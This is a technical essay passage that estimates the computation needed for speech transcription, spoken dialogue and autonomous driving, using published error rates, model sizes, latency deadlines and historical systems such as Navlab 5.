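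The figure of 115 MIPS is probably too low for Sphinx-II at its most accurate. Ravishankar (1996), in *Efficient Algorithms for Speech Recognition*, made the program eight times as fast without losing accuracy. With a 20,000-word vocabulary, it still took about three seconds to process each second of speech on a 175-megahertz workstation. At one instruction per cycle, that is about 525 million instructions for each second of speech after the improvement and 4.2 billion before it. The larger vocabulary accounts for some of the difference from 115 MIPS. Ravishankar also points out that recognition is easy to speed up by considering fewer possible sentences and accepting more errors, and the 1992 demonstration may well have used this method.

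This also helps to reconcile two accounts from the period. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the mid-1990s, says that accurate large-vocabulary recognition had become possible in real time on ordinary workstations, while Ravishankar calls the most accurate research systems far too slow for practical use. Both can be true if the practical systems gave up some accuracy.

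Dragon Systems built its business on that trade-off, aiming for the best recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014, *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*). By the late 1990s, dictation programs running on computers of a few hundred MIPS could transcribe one cooperative person speaking into a good microphone, with vocabularies that seemed unlimited to their users.

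### How accurately people transcribe

The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. For speech at 150 words a minute, a rate of 5% means a mistake about every eight seconds.

For years researchers quoted a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) traces the number to a "personal communication". Two companies later measured it properly, on Switchboard and on CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives:

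| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's program | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after quality checks | 5.1% | 6.8% |

For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Microsoft sent the recordings to a commercial transcription service, where one person typed out the speech and another corrected it. They worked from the same short segments as the program, and Microsoft wanted to measure their normal working standard rather than their best. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM looked for the best transcriber. Microsoft's program made 1.6 times as many mistakes as that transcriber on CallHome, and IBM called human parity there "a distant dream".

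The 2019 survey cites a study in which very careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% and quick ones 9.6%. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that researchers have the original text for read speech, but the only reference for a conversation is another person's transcript, which may itself contain errors. If careful people disagree about one word in 25, a program can't be expected to score much better than 4%, and a scaling curve that runs below that level predicts very little.

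### Counting the operations of a transcription model

OpenAI's Whisper, first released in 2022, is a convenient example because its layout is public. Whisper large v3 has 1.55 billion parameters, split between an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 lists of numbers, 50 for each second. The decoder then uses those lists to write the transcript one token at a time. The encoder and decoder each have 32 layers and a width of 1,280.

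At 150 words a minute, the decoder writes about four tokens a second, counting punctuation. For each second of audio:

- encoder weights: 2 × 629 million × 50 ≈ 6.3e10 FLOPs
- encoder attention: 4 × 1,500 × 1,280 × 32 × 50 ≈ 1.2e10 FLOPs
- preparing the encoder's output for the decoder: 2 × 105 million × 50 ≈ 1.0e10 FLOPs
- decoder: 4 tokens × 1.85 billion ≈ 0.7e10 FLOPs

The total is about 9e10 FLOPs per second of audio. Multiplying all 1.55 billion parameters by 2 × 50 would overestimate it at 1.6e11, because the decoder uses most of its weights only when it writes a token.

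This count applies to a long recording that the program cuts into full 30-second pieces. Whisper pads any shorter clip with silence to 30 seconds, so a three-second command takes nearly as much computation as half a minute of speech. A live-captioning program that transcribes the latest 30 seconds again every second needs 30 times the computation, or nearly 3e12 FLOP/s.

Smaller models need far less computation. Useful Sensors built Moonshine for phones and other small devices. Its smallest version has 27 million parameters and takes about 42 steps for each second of sound. Using every parameter at every step would require 2 × 27 million × 42 ≈ 2.3e9 FLOP/s, but the true figure is lower because some of the parameters are in a decoder that runs only when the model outputs text. NVIDIA's FastConformer CTC Large has about 115 million parameters but takes only 12.5 steps a second, so it needs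 about 2.9e9 FLOP/s. Both figures are close to the 1e9 FLOP/s that Drexler used for Baidu's Deep Speech 2 in his comparison with the brain. Baidu's claim that Deep Speech 2 was competitive with people covered only read speech.

### Accuracy, speed and an upper bound

Operation counts don't measure how well a model transcribes. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare 86 systems (as of March 2026) on recordings that include audiobooks, meetings, financial calls and European Parliament speeches. They ran the open models on the same type of chip, an NVIDIA A100, usually with 64 clips at a time.

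They give speed as the inverse real-time factor, which is the length of the audio divided by the processing time. A program keeps up with live speech if this factor is above 1. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 has an inverse factor of 3,390, so it can transcribe an hour of speech in just over a second. Dividing the chip's peak rate by this factor gives an upper bound on a model's FLOPs per second of audio, in the same way as for models timed in tokens per second.

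The A100's peak rate is 312 trillion FLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The last column of the table is calculated from the models' parameters. The Voxtral figure uses an assumed rate of 12.5 audio tokens a second and includes the encoder and the written transcript.

| Model | Word error rate | Inverse real-time factor | Upper bound, FLOPs per second of audio | Estimated count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
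| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | 5.9e11 | not estimated |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 6.05% | 3,390 | 9.2e10 | 1.5e10 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small 24B | 6.62% | 54.1 | 5.8e12 | 8.5e11 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 7.40% | 2,730 | 1.1e11 | 2.8e10 |
| OpenAI Whisper large v3 | 7.44% | 146 | 2.1e12 | 9e10 |
| NVIDIA FastConformer CTC Large | 8.96% | 6,400 | 4.9e10 | 2.9e9 |

The bounds are between 4 and 23 times the estimated counts. Whisper's bound is among the loosest, partly because Whisper pads clips with silence. If the clips last ten seconds on average, Whisper does about three times the estimated amount of computation per second of real speech, and the chip's utilisation is about 12% instead of 4%.

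Parakeet TDT's upper bound is more useful than its count because the bound depends only on the measured speed and the chip's rating. An error rate of 6.05% on these recordings requires at most 9.2e10 FLOP/s. Whisper uses about the same amount of computation and has a higher error rate.

Much of the difference in speed comes from the decoder. A CTC decoder labels every time step at once, and a TDT decoder also predicts how many steps it can skip. The most accurate open models use a transformer to generate the transcript token by token, which is slower but lets each word depend on the words before it. Cohere's model makes about 10% fewer errors than Parakeet TDT but takes over six times as long.

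Model size affects accuracy less than you might expect. IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 has an error rate of 6.00% with 2 billion parameters and 5.76% with 8 billion. The later Granite Speech 4.0 reaches 5.52% with only 1 billion. Parakeet TDT also has a lower error rate than the larger Parakeet CTC. These models differ in training and design as well as size, so it would be a mistake to fit a scaling curve to them.

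The leaderboard has no human score. The 5.42% here can't be compared with the 5.1% on Switchboard, because the recordings are different and Srivastav and colleagues remove fillers such as "um" before scoring.

### Following the meaning

A transcript can contain mistakes and still convey the right meaning. In a late test of Hearsay-II, 19% of sentences had at least one wrong word, but only 9% led to the wrong database query. The test had just 23 sentences, so this is a difference of about two sentences. The survey of human transcription errors reports that many mistakes, by both people and machines, involve short grammatical words and responses such as "uh-huh". The computation needed to understand speech therefore depends less on removing the last few word errors than on the model that interprets the words.

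The cheapest approach is to transcribe the speech and give the text to a language model. Suppose Parakeet TDT passes four tokens a second to a model with 3 billion active parameters:

1.5e10 + 2 × 3 billion × 4 ≈ 4e10 FLOP/s

A speech language model processes sound directly as audio tokens. At two FLOPs per active parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters and 12.5 audio tokens a second needs 2e11 FLOP/s. The same model reading a transcript at four tokens a second would need about a third as much. The extra computation lets the speech model use information that a transcript leaves out, such as a sarcastic tone or the hesitation before a "yes".

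These rates cover listening only. If the model generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, that adds 1.6e13 FLOPs, as much as 80 seconds of listening.

### Holding a conversation

People usually begin a reply about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. A system that recognises speech, composes an answer and then reads it out has trouble replying that quickly. It has to decide when the speaker has finished, commonly by waiting for a stretch of silence, and a faster chip doesn't shorten that wait.

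The next delay does depend on the chip. Ten seconds of speech make about 40 text tokens, and a model with 8 billion parameters needs 6.4e11 FLOPs to read them. If the model starts reading only when the speaker stops and must finish within a tenth of a second, it needs 6.4e12 FLOP/s. If it reads the words as they arrive, it could do nearly all of this work before the speaker stops.

Moshi, a model from the French laboratory Kyutai, listens and speaks at the same time instead of taking turns. It works in steps of 80 milliseconds. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) describes how a separate network called Mimi compresses each speaker's sound from 24,000 samples a second to 12.5 frames a second, with eight tokens in each frame. At every step, according to *RetroThinker* (2026), the main transformer takes in the user's speech, Moshi's speech and the text of Moshi's words,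 and predicts the next piece of text. A smaller transformer then produces the eight tokens for Moshi's next frame of sound.

The main transformer has 7 billion parameters, so:

2 × 7 billion × 12.5 ≈ 1.8e11 FLOP/s

Moshi's main transformer runs once per step, although each step involves 17 tokens: eight for the user, eight for Moshi and one for text. Counting a separate run for each token would give 3e12 FLOP/s, which is 17 times too high.

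The smaller parts add little. If the second transformer uses 100 million parameters for each token, it needs 2 × 100 million × 8 × 12.5 = 2e10 FLOP/s. Attention over the last four minutes of conversation takes about another 2e10 FLOP/s, assuming 32 layers with a width of 4,096. Including Mimi's computation, the total should still be a little over 2e11 FLOP/s.

Moshi's delay is 160 milliseconds in theory, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives 200 milliseconds in practice on NVIDIA's L4 chip. The arithmetic uses less than 0.2% of the L4's peak rate of about 121 trillion FLOP/s. Memory bandwidth is much closer to its limit. At two bytes per parameter, the chip has to read 14 billion bytes 12.5 times a second, which is 175 billion bytes a second, and it can read at most 300 billion. The 7-billion-parameter text model timed on an L4 in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* took 63 milliseconds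 per token, which would leave only 17 milliseconds of each 80-millisecond Moshi step for everything else.

Moshi answers on time, but less accurately than the text model Kyutai built it from. In Kyutai's tests with spoken general-knowledge questions, Moshi got about 62% right on an easy set and 23% on a trivia set. The text model got 75% and 56% on the written questions. The two models are about the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Moshi seems to have lost some of its knowledge in learning to speak, or to have become less able to use it.

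Later models do better on spoken questions. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its gpt-realtime model scored about 83% on Big Bench Audio, a set of reasoning problems read aloud, compared with 66% for its December 2024 model. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from more computation. Voxtral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, needs about 6e11 FLOP/s just to process incoming speech. If a leading system has 100 billion active parameters and takes 12.5 steps a second, it needs 2.5e12 FLOP/s.

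Real-time speech models can already run on modest hardware. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026) lists a real-time version of Voxtral, with about 4 billion parameters, among the models it ran on a single consumer graphics card. At 12.5 steps a second, a model that size needs about 1e11 FLOP/s. But this model transcribes speech and doesn't have to generate a reply.

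### Where listeners still do better

Error rates rise when recordings are longer and people speak more freely. Whisper large v3 has an error rate of 7.44% on the leaderboard's short clips and 11.2% on its long recordings, which include interviews and company earnings calls. On the long recordings, the best open model has an error rate of 9.73% and the best commercial model, ElevenLabs Scribe v2, has 7.32%. Part of the increase may come from how programs split up long recordings and how they handle hesitations, which people follow easily.

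**Noise and overlapping talkers** are difficult for people too. Microsoft blamed CallHome's high human error rate on informal speech, poor recording conditions and several people sharing one telephone line. IBM's transcriber still reached an error rate of 6.8% on CallHome, so careful listening recovers much of the speech that at first seems unintelligible. One remedy is to separate the voices and transcribe each one. For three talkers, this would triple Parakeet TDT's computation to about 4.5e10 FLOP/s, plus whatever the separation takes. That much computation is feasible, but the extra transcription doesn't help the program separate the voices correctly.

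Speech recognisers make more errors on rare accents mainly because their training included too few examples, which more computation at the time of use wouldn't supply. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from five large companies and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. The researchers suggested that the systems had been trained on too little speech from Black Americans. Those systems are old now, but the same shortage would have the same effect on a newer model.

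Covering more kinds of speech can also make a model of fixed size less accurate on the kinds it already handled. When NVIDIA extended Parakeet TDT from English to 25 languages, its English error rate rose from 6.05% to 6.32%. Canary 1B's rose from 6.50% to 7.15% when its coverage grew from four languages to 25. Meta's Omnilingual model, which covers 1,676 languages with about 7 billion parameters, has an English error rate of 8.14%. A larger model might avoid this loss of accuracy, so a system for everyone's speech could need more computation than one for standard English. The increases for Parakeet and Canary are small enough that a few times as much computation would probably be enough.

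### A range for each task

| Task | Budget in FLOP/s | What the ends of the range assume | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing words | 3e9 to 1e11 | FastConformer CTC Large; Whisper large v3 | Near professional accuracy on clear speech, worse in difficult conditions |
| Following the meaning | 4e10 to 3e12 | Parakeet TDT with a small text model; a speech model with 100 billion active parameters | No agreed human score |
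| Conversation without awkward pauses | 2e11 to 3e12 | Moshi; a model with 100 billion active parameters | Moshi replies on time but knows much less than a text model of its size |

The upper figure for meaning and conversation depends on a guess about the size of leading models. It also excludes long reasoning, for which a pause of a fifth of a second is too short.

Memory bandwidth is again the tighter limit when choosing a computer. Supplying 2.5e12 FLOP/s would take about 0.5% of the Jetson T5000's dense 8-bit rating. But to take 12.5 steps a second, a model with 100 billion active parameters, stored at one byte each, would have to read 1.25 trillion bytes a second. The Jetson has less than a quarter of that bandwidth, though it could run Moshi.

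## Driving: deriving the load from cameras, speed and reaction time

Part of the estimate for driving comes from physics, because a car keeps moving while its computer works. The time the computer has to respond depends on the car's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.

### From sensors to steering

Most self-driving cars divide the work into stages. *Rise of the Autonomous Machines* (Liu and Gaudiot, 2021) describes a typical system for Level 4 automation, in which a car drives itself within set conditions with no human ready to take over. The system uses cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses.

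| Stage | What it does | Times per second |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Finds objects in the sensor data | 30 for cameras, 10 for LiDAR and radar |
| Predicting | Tracks each object and forecasts its path | 10 |
| Planning | Chooses the car's own path | 10 |
| Controlling | Turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands | 100 |

The car needs a new command every 10 milliseconds, whether or not the earlier stages have finished. If perception is late, the car acts on outdated information about the road.

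Perceiving takes most of the operations because it handles the raw data. One camera produces 20 to 40 million bytes a second, according to Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving*. The later stages work from a list of objects. Suppose a prediction network with 1 million parameters reads 20 past positions for each of 60 objects, ten times a second:

2 × 1 million × 20 × 60 × 10 ≈ 2.4e10 FLOP/s

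A small image classifier needs about as much at ten images a second.

Controlling the car can take very little computation. *Milestones in Autonomous Driving and Intelligent Vehicles Part I* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods. The simplest, PID control, corrects the steering according to the present error, its running total and its rate of change. At about ten operations per correction, controlling both steering and speed 100 times a second takes 2,000 FLOP/s. Model predictive control takes much more computation because it solves an optimisation problem over the next stretch of road for every command. But even a million operations per command would come to only 1e8 FLOP/s at 100 commands a second.

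Measurements on real cars also suggest that perception is the largest part of the load. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded more than 200 hours of driving by Pony.ai's Level 4 test cars. Perception took 74% of the computer's response time, and LiDAR processing took most of that. The 74% is a share of time rather than of operations, and many of the programs weren't neural networks.

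### The deadline

Liu and colleagues give a common rule for the deadline. A car in a city should respond at least once for every metre it travels. At 40 km/h it covers 11.1 metres a second, so:

1 metre ÷ 11.1 metres per second = 0.09 seconds, or 90 milliseconds

The same rule gives 50 milliseconds at 72 km/h and 30 milliseconds at 120 km/h. The 2025 survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* describes responding in under 50 milliseconds as a requirement that driving models built on vision-language models do not meet.

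Human drivers take about 0.7 seconds to reach the brake pedal when they know a signal is coming, and about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them, according to Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies. At 40 km/h, a surprised driver travels almost 17 metres before braking, compared with one metre for a computer that responds in 90 milliseconds. In either case, the car then needs another 12.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 4.9 metres per second squared, which is firm but not extreme.

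So a computer can react as fast as a person without meeting the one-metre rule. The rule is also too strict at high speed. At 120 km/h, braking equally hard takes 113 metres, and cutting the response time from 90 milliseconds to 30 saves only two metres. Doing the same work per response in a third of the time takes three times the FLOP/s.

General-purpose AI models are far too slow for either standard. *DrivingBench* (2026) let several of them drive a real Toyota Corolla. The median time before a model issued a motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Fable. At 40 km/h, a car travels 54 metres in 4.9 seconds. With the car already rolling, the steering also took a median of 1.9 seconds to complete 90% of a change, a delay that a faster computer wouldn't shorten.

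### Why the slowest responses matter

Suppose a computer takes 60 milliseconds for 99 frames out of 100 and 500 milliseconds for the other one. Its average is about 64 milliseconds, within the 90-millisecond deadline. But at ten frames a second, it misses the deadline once every ten seconds, and at 40 km/h the car travels 5.6 metres during each 500-millisecond response.

Zhao and colleagues found that the longest delays typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents. Close, densely packed objects reflect more laser pulses, which gives the LiDAR programs more data to process. In one case, an SUV crossed an intersection at high speed as the test car was about to enter. The car recognised it within one LiDAR scan and braked hard, but slightly slower perception would have caused a collision.

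Delays can also build up. The LiDAR made a new scan every 100 milliseconds, so a program that took longer was still processing one scan when the next arrived. Once processing took more than 100 milliseconds, the total response time rose much more steeply. Zhao and colleagues report that LiDAR processing either overran a few times by accident or kept overrunning for more than 100 scans in a row (over ten seconds).

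An estimate should therefore count the operations needed for a crowded scene, with many objects close by. This matters for LiDAR programs and any network that runs once per object, but a convolutional detector needs about the same amount of computation however crowded the scene is. Zhao and colleagues point out that even the slowest response isn't a complete measure of safety, because the same delay may be harmless on an empty street and fatal behind a braking lorry.

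### The load from twelve cameras

Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, estimated the load for a car with twelve cameras. They assumed that a detector called SSD-Large processes every frame at 1,200 × 1,200 pixels, and took its cost from MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests. MLPerf lists the detector at 433 billion operations per frame. They added 20% for networks that find lanes, free space and blocked cameras, on the assumption that these can reuse much of the detector's work. At 30 frames a second:

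433 billion × 12 cameras × 30 frames × 1.2 ≈ 1.9e14 FLOP/s

At 20–40% utilisation, that takes a chip with a peak of 4.7e14 to 9.4e14 FLOP/s. The estimate leaves out LiDAR, radar, locating the car on a map, and planning.

The result depends heavily on the detector. YOLO-v8n would need about 31 billion FLOPs for a frame of that size, which lowers the total by a factor of 14, to 1.3e13 FLOP/s. YOLO-v8n also scores higher than SSD-Large on the COCO photographs, although that doesn't show it would be better at spotting a distant pedestrian at dusk.

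Lowering the frame rate saves less than it seems to, because the deadline still applies. One frame from each camera takes 6.2e12 FLOPs with SSD-Large, including the extra 20%. At ten frames a second, the average load is 6.2e13 FLOP/s. But if perception may use 74% of a 90-millisecond response, it has 67 milliseconds for those frames:

6.2e12 FLOPs ÷ 0.067 seconds ≈ 9.3e13 FLOP/s

The computer must be 50% faster than the average load requires, so it is idle for a third of the time. At 30 frames a second, the deadline does not increase the speed required, because the computer must already finish each set of frames within 33 milliseconds to keep up.

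### How often each camera needs processing

The main idea of *Zhuyi* is that a camera's frame rate can depend on how soon something in its view could hit the car. The method has four steps:

1. Take the position and speed of each object that a camera can see, and predict its path.
2. Assume a response delay of one second. Calculate how far the car would travel before reacting and then while braking hard.
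3. Check that this distance is at most 90% of the gap, and that the car ends up no faster than 90% of the object's speed. If either check fails, shorten the delay by 33 milliseconds and try again.
4. Take the shortest delay that any object in the camera's view requires. The camera's frame rate is one divided by that delay.

The method also allows time for the perception system to confirm an object over several frames.

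A stationary obstacle shows how the rate changes with distance. At 40 km/h, the car needs 12.6 metres to brake. This leaves the following time to react, including any time for confirmation:

| Distance to obstacle | 90% of distance | Left after braking | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 27 m | 14.4 m | 1.3 s |
| 20 m | 18 m | 5.4 m | 0.49 s |
| 15 m | 13.5 m | 0.9 m | 0.08 s |

If the obstacle appears closer than 14 metres, no frame rate satisfies the check. A very high rate helps only when the obstacle appears just beyond that distance. Hsiao and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the speeds. Few situations required 15 frames a second or more, because in most of the harder ones a collision was already unavoidable.

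They tested the method with NVIDIA's driving software in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road. To find the rate each scenario required, they ran it at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second and looked for collisions. In five scenarios, one frame a second was enough. In the most demanding scenario, the car was travelling at 40 mph with traffic on both sides when the vehicle ahead swerved away and revealed a stationary obstacle. This scenario required six frames a second, and the method's highest estimates for it were between 6.5 and 11.7. The estimates were above the required rate in every scenario.

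Side cameras often needed only one or two frames a second. Hsiao and colleagues added up the estimates for the three cameras they studied and found that the car never needed more than 32 frames a second in total, 36% of the 90 it would process at the full rate. In seven of the nine scenarios, it needed 12% or less. If the same savings held for all twelve cameras, the load with SSD-Large would fall from 1.9e14 FLOP/s to at most about 7e13, and often to about 2e13.

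The calculation itself costs very little. With two objects and one predicted path for each, it takes about 60,000 operations.

The 36% figure shouldn't be generalized, because it comes from only nine scenarios, in which "safe" meant only that the car didn't collide. The method also considers only objects the car has already detected, so it can't be used to estimate how often a camera should check an empty pavement for a child about to run out. Hsiao and colleagues leave hidden and undetected objects to future work.

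### Planning around 60 moving objects

A much larger estimate comes from planning. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, considers a busy street with 60 moving objects. Perrone, who founded a company that makes self-driving systems, treats planning as multi-agent path finding, the problem of finding routes for many agents so that none collide. Exact solutions become exponentially harder as agents are added, and Perrone takes the number of operations to be 2 to the power of the number of objects. With a new plan every 100 milliseconds:

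2^60 × 10 ≈ 1.2e18 × 10 ≈ 1e19 operations per second

This figure assumes that every object has two choices, such as going or yielding, and that each combination takes one operation. With 50 objects, the figure drops by a factor of a thousand, to about 1e16.

Perrone acknowledges that real cars rarely attempt such a search, and multiplies the figure by five reduction factors:

| Shortcut | Factor |
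|---|---|
| Consider only about 20 of the 60 objects | 0.33 |
| Make a full plan every 500 milliseconds | 0.2 |
| Model distant objects coarsely | 0.2 |
| Plan locally, lane by lane | 0.1 |
| Restrict the car to certain routes and speeds | 0.5 |

The product is 0.00066, which gives about 7e15 operations per second. Perrone instead uses 0.0001 as an example and says that it reduces 1e19 to around 1e16, but the correct result is 1e15. The error affects the paper's later forecast of when car computers will be fast enough. If they start from 1e13 operations per second in 2024 and double in speed every two and a half years, they would reach 1e16 in 25 years but 1e15 in 17.

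The first factor has a more serious problem. If the work really doubles with each object, then considering 20 objects instead of 60 doesn't divide it by three. It divides it by 2^40, about a trillion:

2^20 × 10 ≈ 1e7 operations per second

A cheap processor could do that. Perrone's formula can therefore give almost any answer, depending on how many objects count as relevant.

Drivers don't have to solve this problem at all. Multi-agent path finding suits a warehouse where one computer directs every robot. A driver controls one car and only has to predict what the others will do. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 possible paths for its own car with three possible futures for the other 60 objects, checking 40 moments in each and using 20 FLOPs per check:

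1,000 × 3 × 60 × 40 × 20 × 10 plans per second ≈ 1.4e9 FLOP/s

The work now grows in proportion to the number of objects, but it grows faster if the planner considers how road users affect one another. If each of the five nearest objects has three choices, the planner has 3^5 = 243 combined futures to evaluate instead of three, which raises the total to 1.2e11 FLOP/s. That is still less than a thousandth of the load of running SSD-Large on twelve cameras.

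Perrone also calculates that 50 objects can be in 10^1000 different combined states, a number that is little help in estimating the work needed to handle one of them. For example, SSD-Large processes any colour image of 1,200 × 1,200 pixels in 433 billion operations, although more than 10^10,000,000 such images are possible.

### From video to a path in one network

An end-to-end model replaces most of the stages with one neural network. The most direct kind turns video into driving commands. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the company comma.ai that takes images from two cameras and outputs how sharply to turn and how much to accelerate. It runs in a driver-assistance product. The paper's parameter counts of 250 million to 1 billion are for the simulator that helped train the network, so they don't show how much computation the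 car needs.

A better example for counting computation is the model in *AUGUstus* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), built at Peking University and the car maker XPeng. It starts from a general vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. It takes in two seconds of video from three forward-facing cameras, as four frames of 2,048 × 512 pixels, and outputs eight points along the car's path over the next four seconds. A conventional controller can turn those points into steering.

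The context is about 2,257 tokens, and the eight points add one token each. To estimate the image encoder, assume that it has half a billion parameters and merges the frames in pairs, which gives 8,192 patches. For each decision:

- language model: 2 × 2 billion × 2,265 tokens ≈ 9.1e12 FLOPs
- image encoder: 2 × 0.5 billion × 8,192 patches ≈ 8.2e12 FLOPs

Each decision takes a total of 1.7e13 FLOPs. The model makes 12 decisions a second on a real car, so it needs about 2e14 FLOP/s, plus perhaps a quarter more for attention.

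The measured speed supports this estimate. On an H800, a data-centre chip with the same peak rate as the H100, one decision takes 73.6 milliseconds. The chip could perform at most 7.3e13 FLOPs in that time, so the estimate implies a utilisation of 24%, which is normal for this kind of work. At 12 decisions a second, that maximum gives an upper bound of 8.7e14 FLOP/s.

In the car, a decision takes 83 milliseconds, just within the deadline for 40 km/h. The model is this fast because it produces all eight points in a single pass. Ye and colleagues also trained a version that first describes the surrounding traffic in words. That version took 4.6 seconds per decision and scored no better. The 166-token description adds less than a tenth to the language model's arithmetic, but it takes long to produce because the model has to write the tokens one after another. The faster version learned from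 the same descriptions in training but doesn't write them while driving.

The model scored 94.0 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a test based on recorded traffic, where the human drivers' paths score 94.8. A version that refines its path in three passes scored 94.6. The road tests were preliminary and covered assisted driving, so they don't show that 2e14 FLOP/s is enough for a car with nobody ready to take over.

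### One network compared with separate parts

| Part | Assumptions | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Twelve cameras at 30 frames/s; YOLO-v8n or SSD-Large | 1.3e13 to 1.9e14 |
| Predicting | 60 objects, small network | 2e10 |
| Planning | 1,000 paths; 3 or 243 futures | 1e9 to 1e11 |
| Controlling | PID or model predictive control | 2e3 to 1e8 |
| End-to-end model | Three cameras, 12 decisions/s | 2e14 |

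The end-to-end model needs about as much computation as the most computationally demanding version of the separate parts, but it processes only a tenth as many pixels per second. Combining the stages saves almost no computation, because the stages it replaces after perception already needed little. The end-to-end design is appealing because engineers no longer have to write driving rules by hand. It uses more computation per pixel because it relies on a large general-purpose model, which is supposed to help in rare situations that a detector's fixed list of objects doesn't cover.

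Some of that computation is repeated. *FlashDrive* examined Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter driving model, which also takes four frames from each camera as input. It has already processed three of the four for earlier decisions. Storing those results made image encoding and context processing more than three times as fast. If the same method worked for the model by Ye and colleagues, that model's requirement could fall to between 5e13 and 7e13 FLOP/s.

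Larger models still miss the deadline on small computers. Even with all its improvements, *FlashDrive* needed 944 milliseconds per decision on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, the robot computer built around the T5000. A car at 40 km/h travels more than ten metres in that time. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports 99 milliseconds in road tests of an earlier model in the same family, but *FlashDrive* measured the released version at 704 milliseconds before any improvements. NVIDIA tested models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so a response time is useful for an estimate only if the model's size and the chip are also given.

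## Driving: what the computers in self-driving cars show

An estimate based on cameras and deadlines may leave out something that driving requires. A car that drives with nobody ready to take over has to do everything that driving on its roads requires, so its computer is evidently powerful enough for those roads at the crash rate the car achieves. A smaller computer might also be enough.

A car with a supervising driver is much weaker evidence of how much computation driving requires. If the driver takes over for one minute in every hour, that minute may contain the only situations that need much computation.

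### The Strategic Computing plan and Navlab

In 1983 DARPA, the US defence research agency, planned a programme called Strategic Computing. One goal was a driverless vehicle that could travel cross-country at up to 60 km/h, for missions such as reconnaissance. The planners scaled up from laboratory vision programs and estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second (10,000 to 100,000 MIPS). The most powerful conventional computers of the day ran at 30 to 40 MIPS.

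The planners also wanted a navigation program that could apply 7,000 hand-written rules a second. They noted that applying one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. At 20,000 instructions each:

7,000 × 20,000 = 140 million instructions per second

That is 140 MIPS, about 1% of the low estimate for vision, so the planners already expected perception to take most of the computation.

The contractor, Martin Marietta, held a first road-following demonstration in May 1985, described in *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985). The *Time* article *Over Hill, over Dale* said that vision required nearly 10 billion instructions a second, and that the prototype confused shadows with logs and got mixed up at intersections.

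Ten years later, a van called Navlab 5 crossed the United States with a hundredth of that computing power or less. It was the last of five vehicles that Carnegie Mellon University built between 1986 and 1996. *Five CMU Navlabs* (Moravec, 1998) reports that over that time the vehicles' computers went from 1 MIPS to 100, and their longest trips from 10 metres to 5,000 km. *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) reports that Navlab 5 drove itself more than 95% of the way from Washington to San Diego in October 1995. The university's accounts describe a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego that July, so there may have been two crossings.

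100 MIPS may even be too high for Navlab 5. *Back To the Future*, by stowie, quotes one of the builders as saying that the van had one computer, equivalent to a 486DX2, and one 640 × 480 colour camera. The common 66-megahertz version of that processor executed at most about one instruction per cycle, or about 66 MIPS at most.

Navlab 5 needed so little computing power because it did only part of the driving. Its program, RALPH, found the road ahead in the camera image and chose a steering direction. The researchers worked the throttle and brake, as Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute explains in *Navlab 5*. They also steered on newly paved roads without lane markings, in low sun and among shadows, according to Carnegie Mellon University. If the van steered itself for 95% of a 3,000-mile trip, people steered for the other 150 miles.

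So 100 MIPS was enough to steer along most main roads while two people watched for everything else. The planners' figure for the Strategic Computing vehicle was 100 to 1,000 times as high because the vehicle was supposed to find and classify obstacles and recognise landmarks in open country. Even the top of that range, 100 billion instructions a second, is far below the 1.3e13 FLOP/s needed to run a small modern detector on twelve cameras at 30 frames a second.

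### Crash rates without a driver

Several companies now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In April 2026, etn.se's *Halva Teslas flotta klarar inte självkörning* listed Waymo and the Chinese companies WeRide and Pony.ai as operators of unsupervised robotaxis. Amazon's Zoox runs purpose-built vehicles, and Tesla has a smaller service in Texas.

Only Waymo's crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. Self-driving car companies in the US have to report their crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo.

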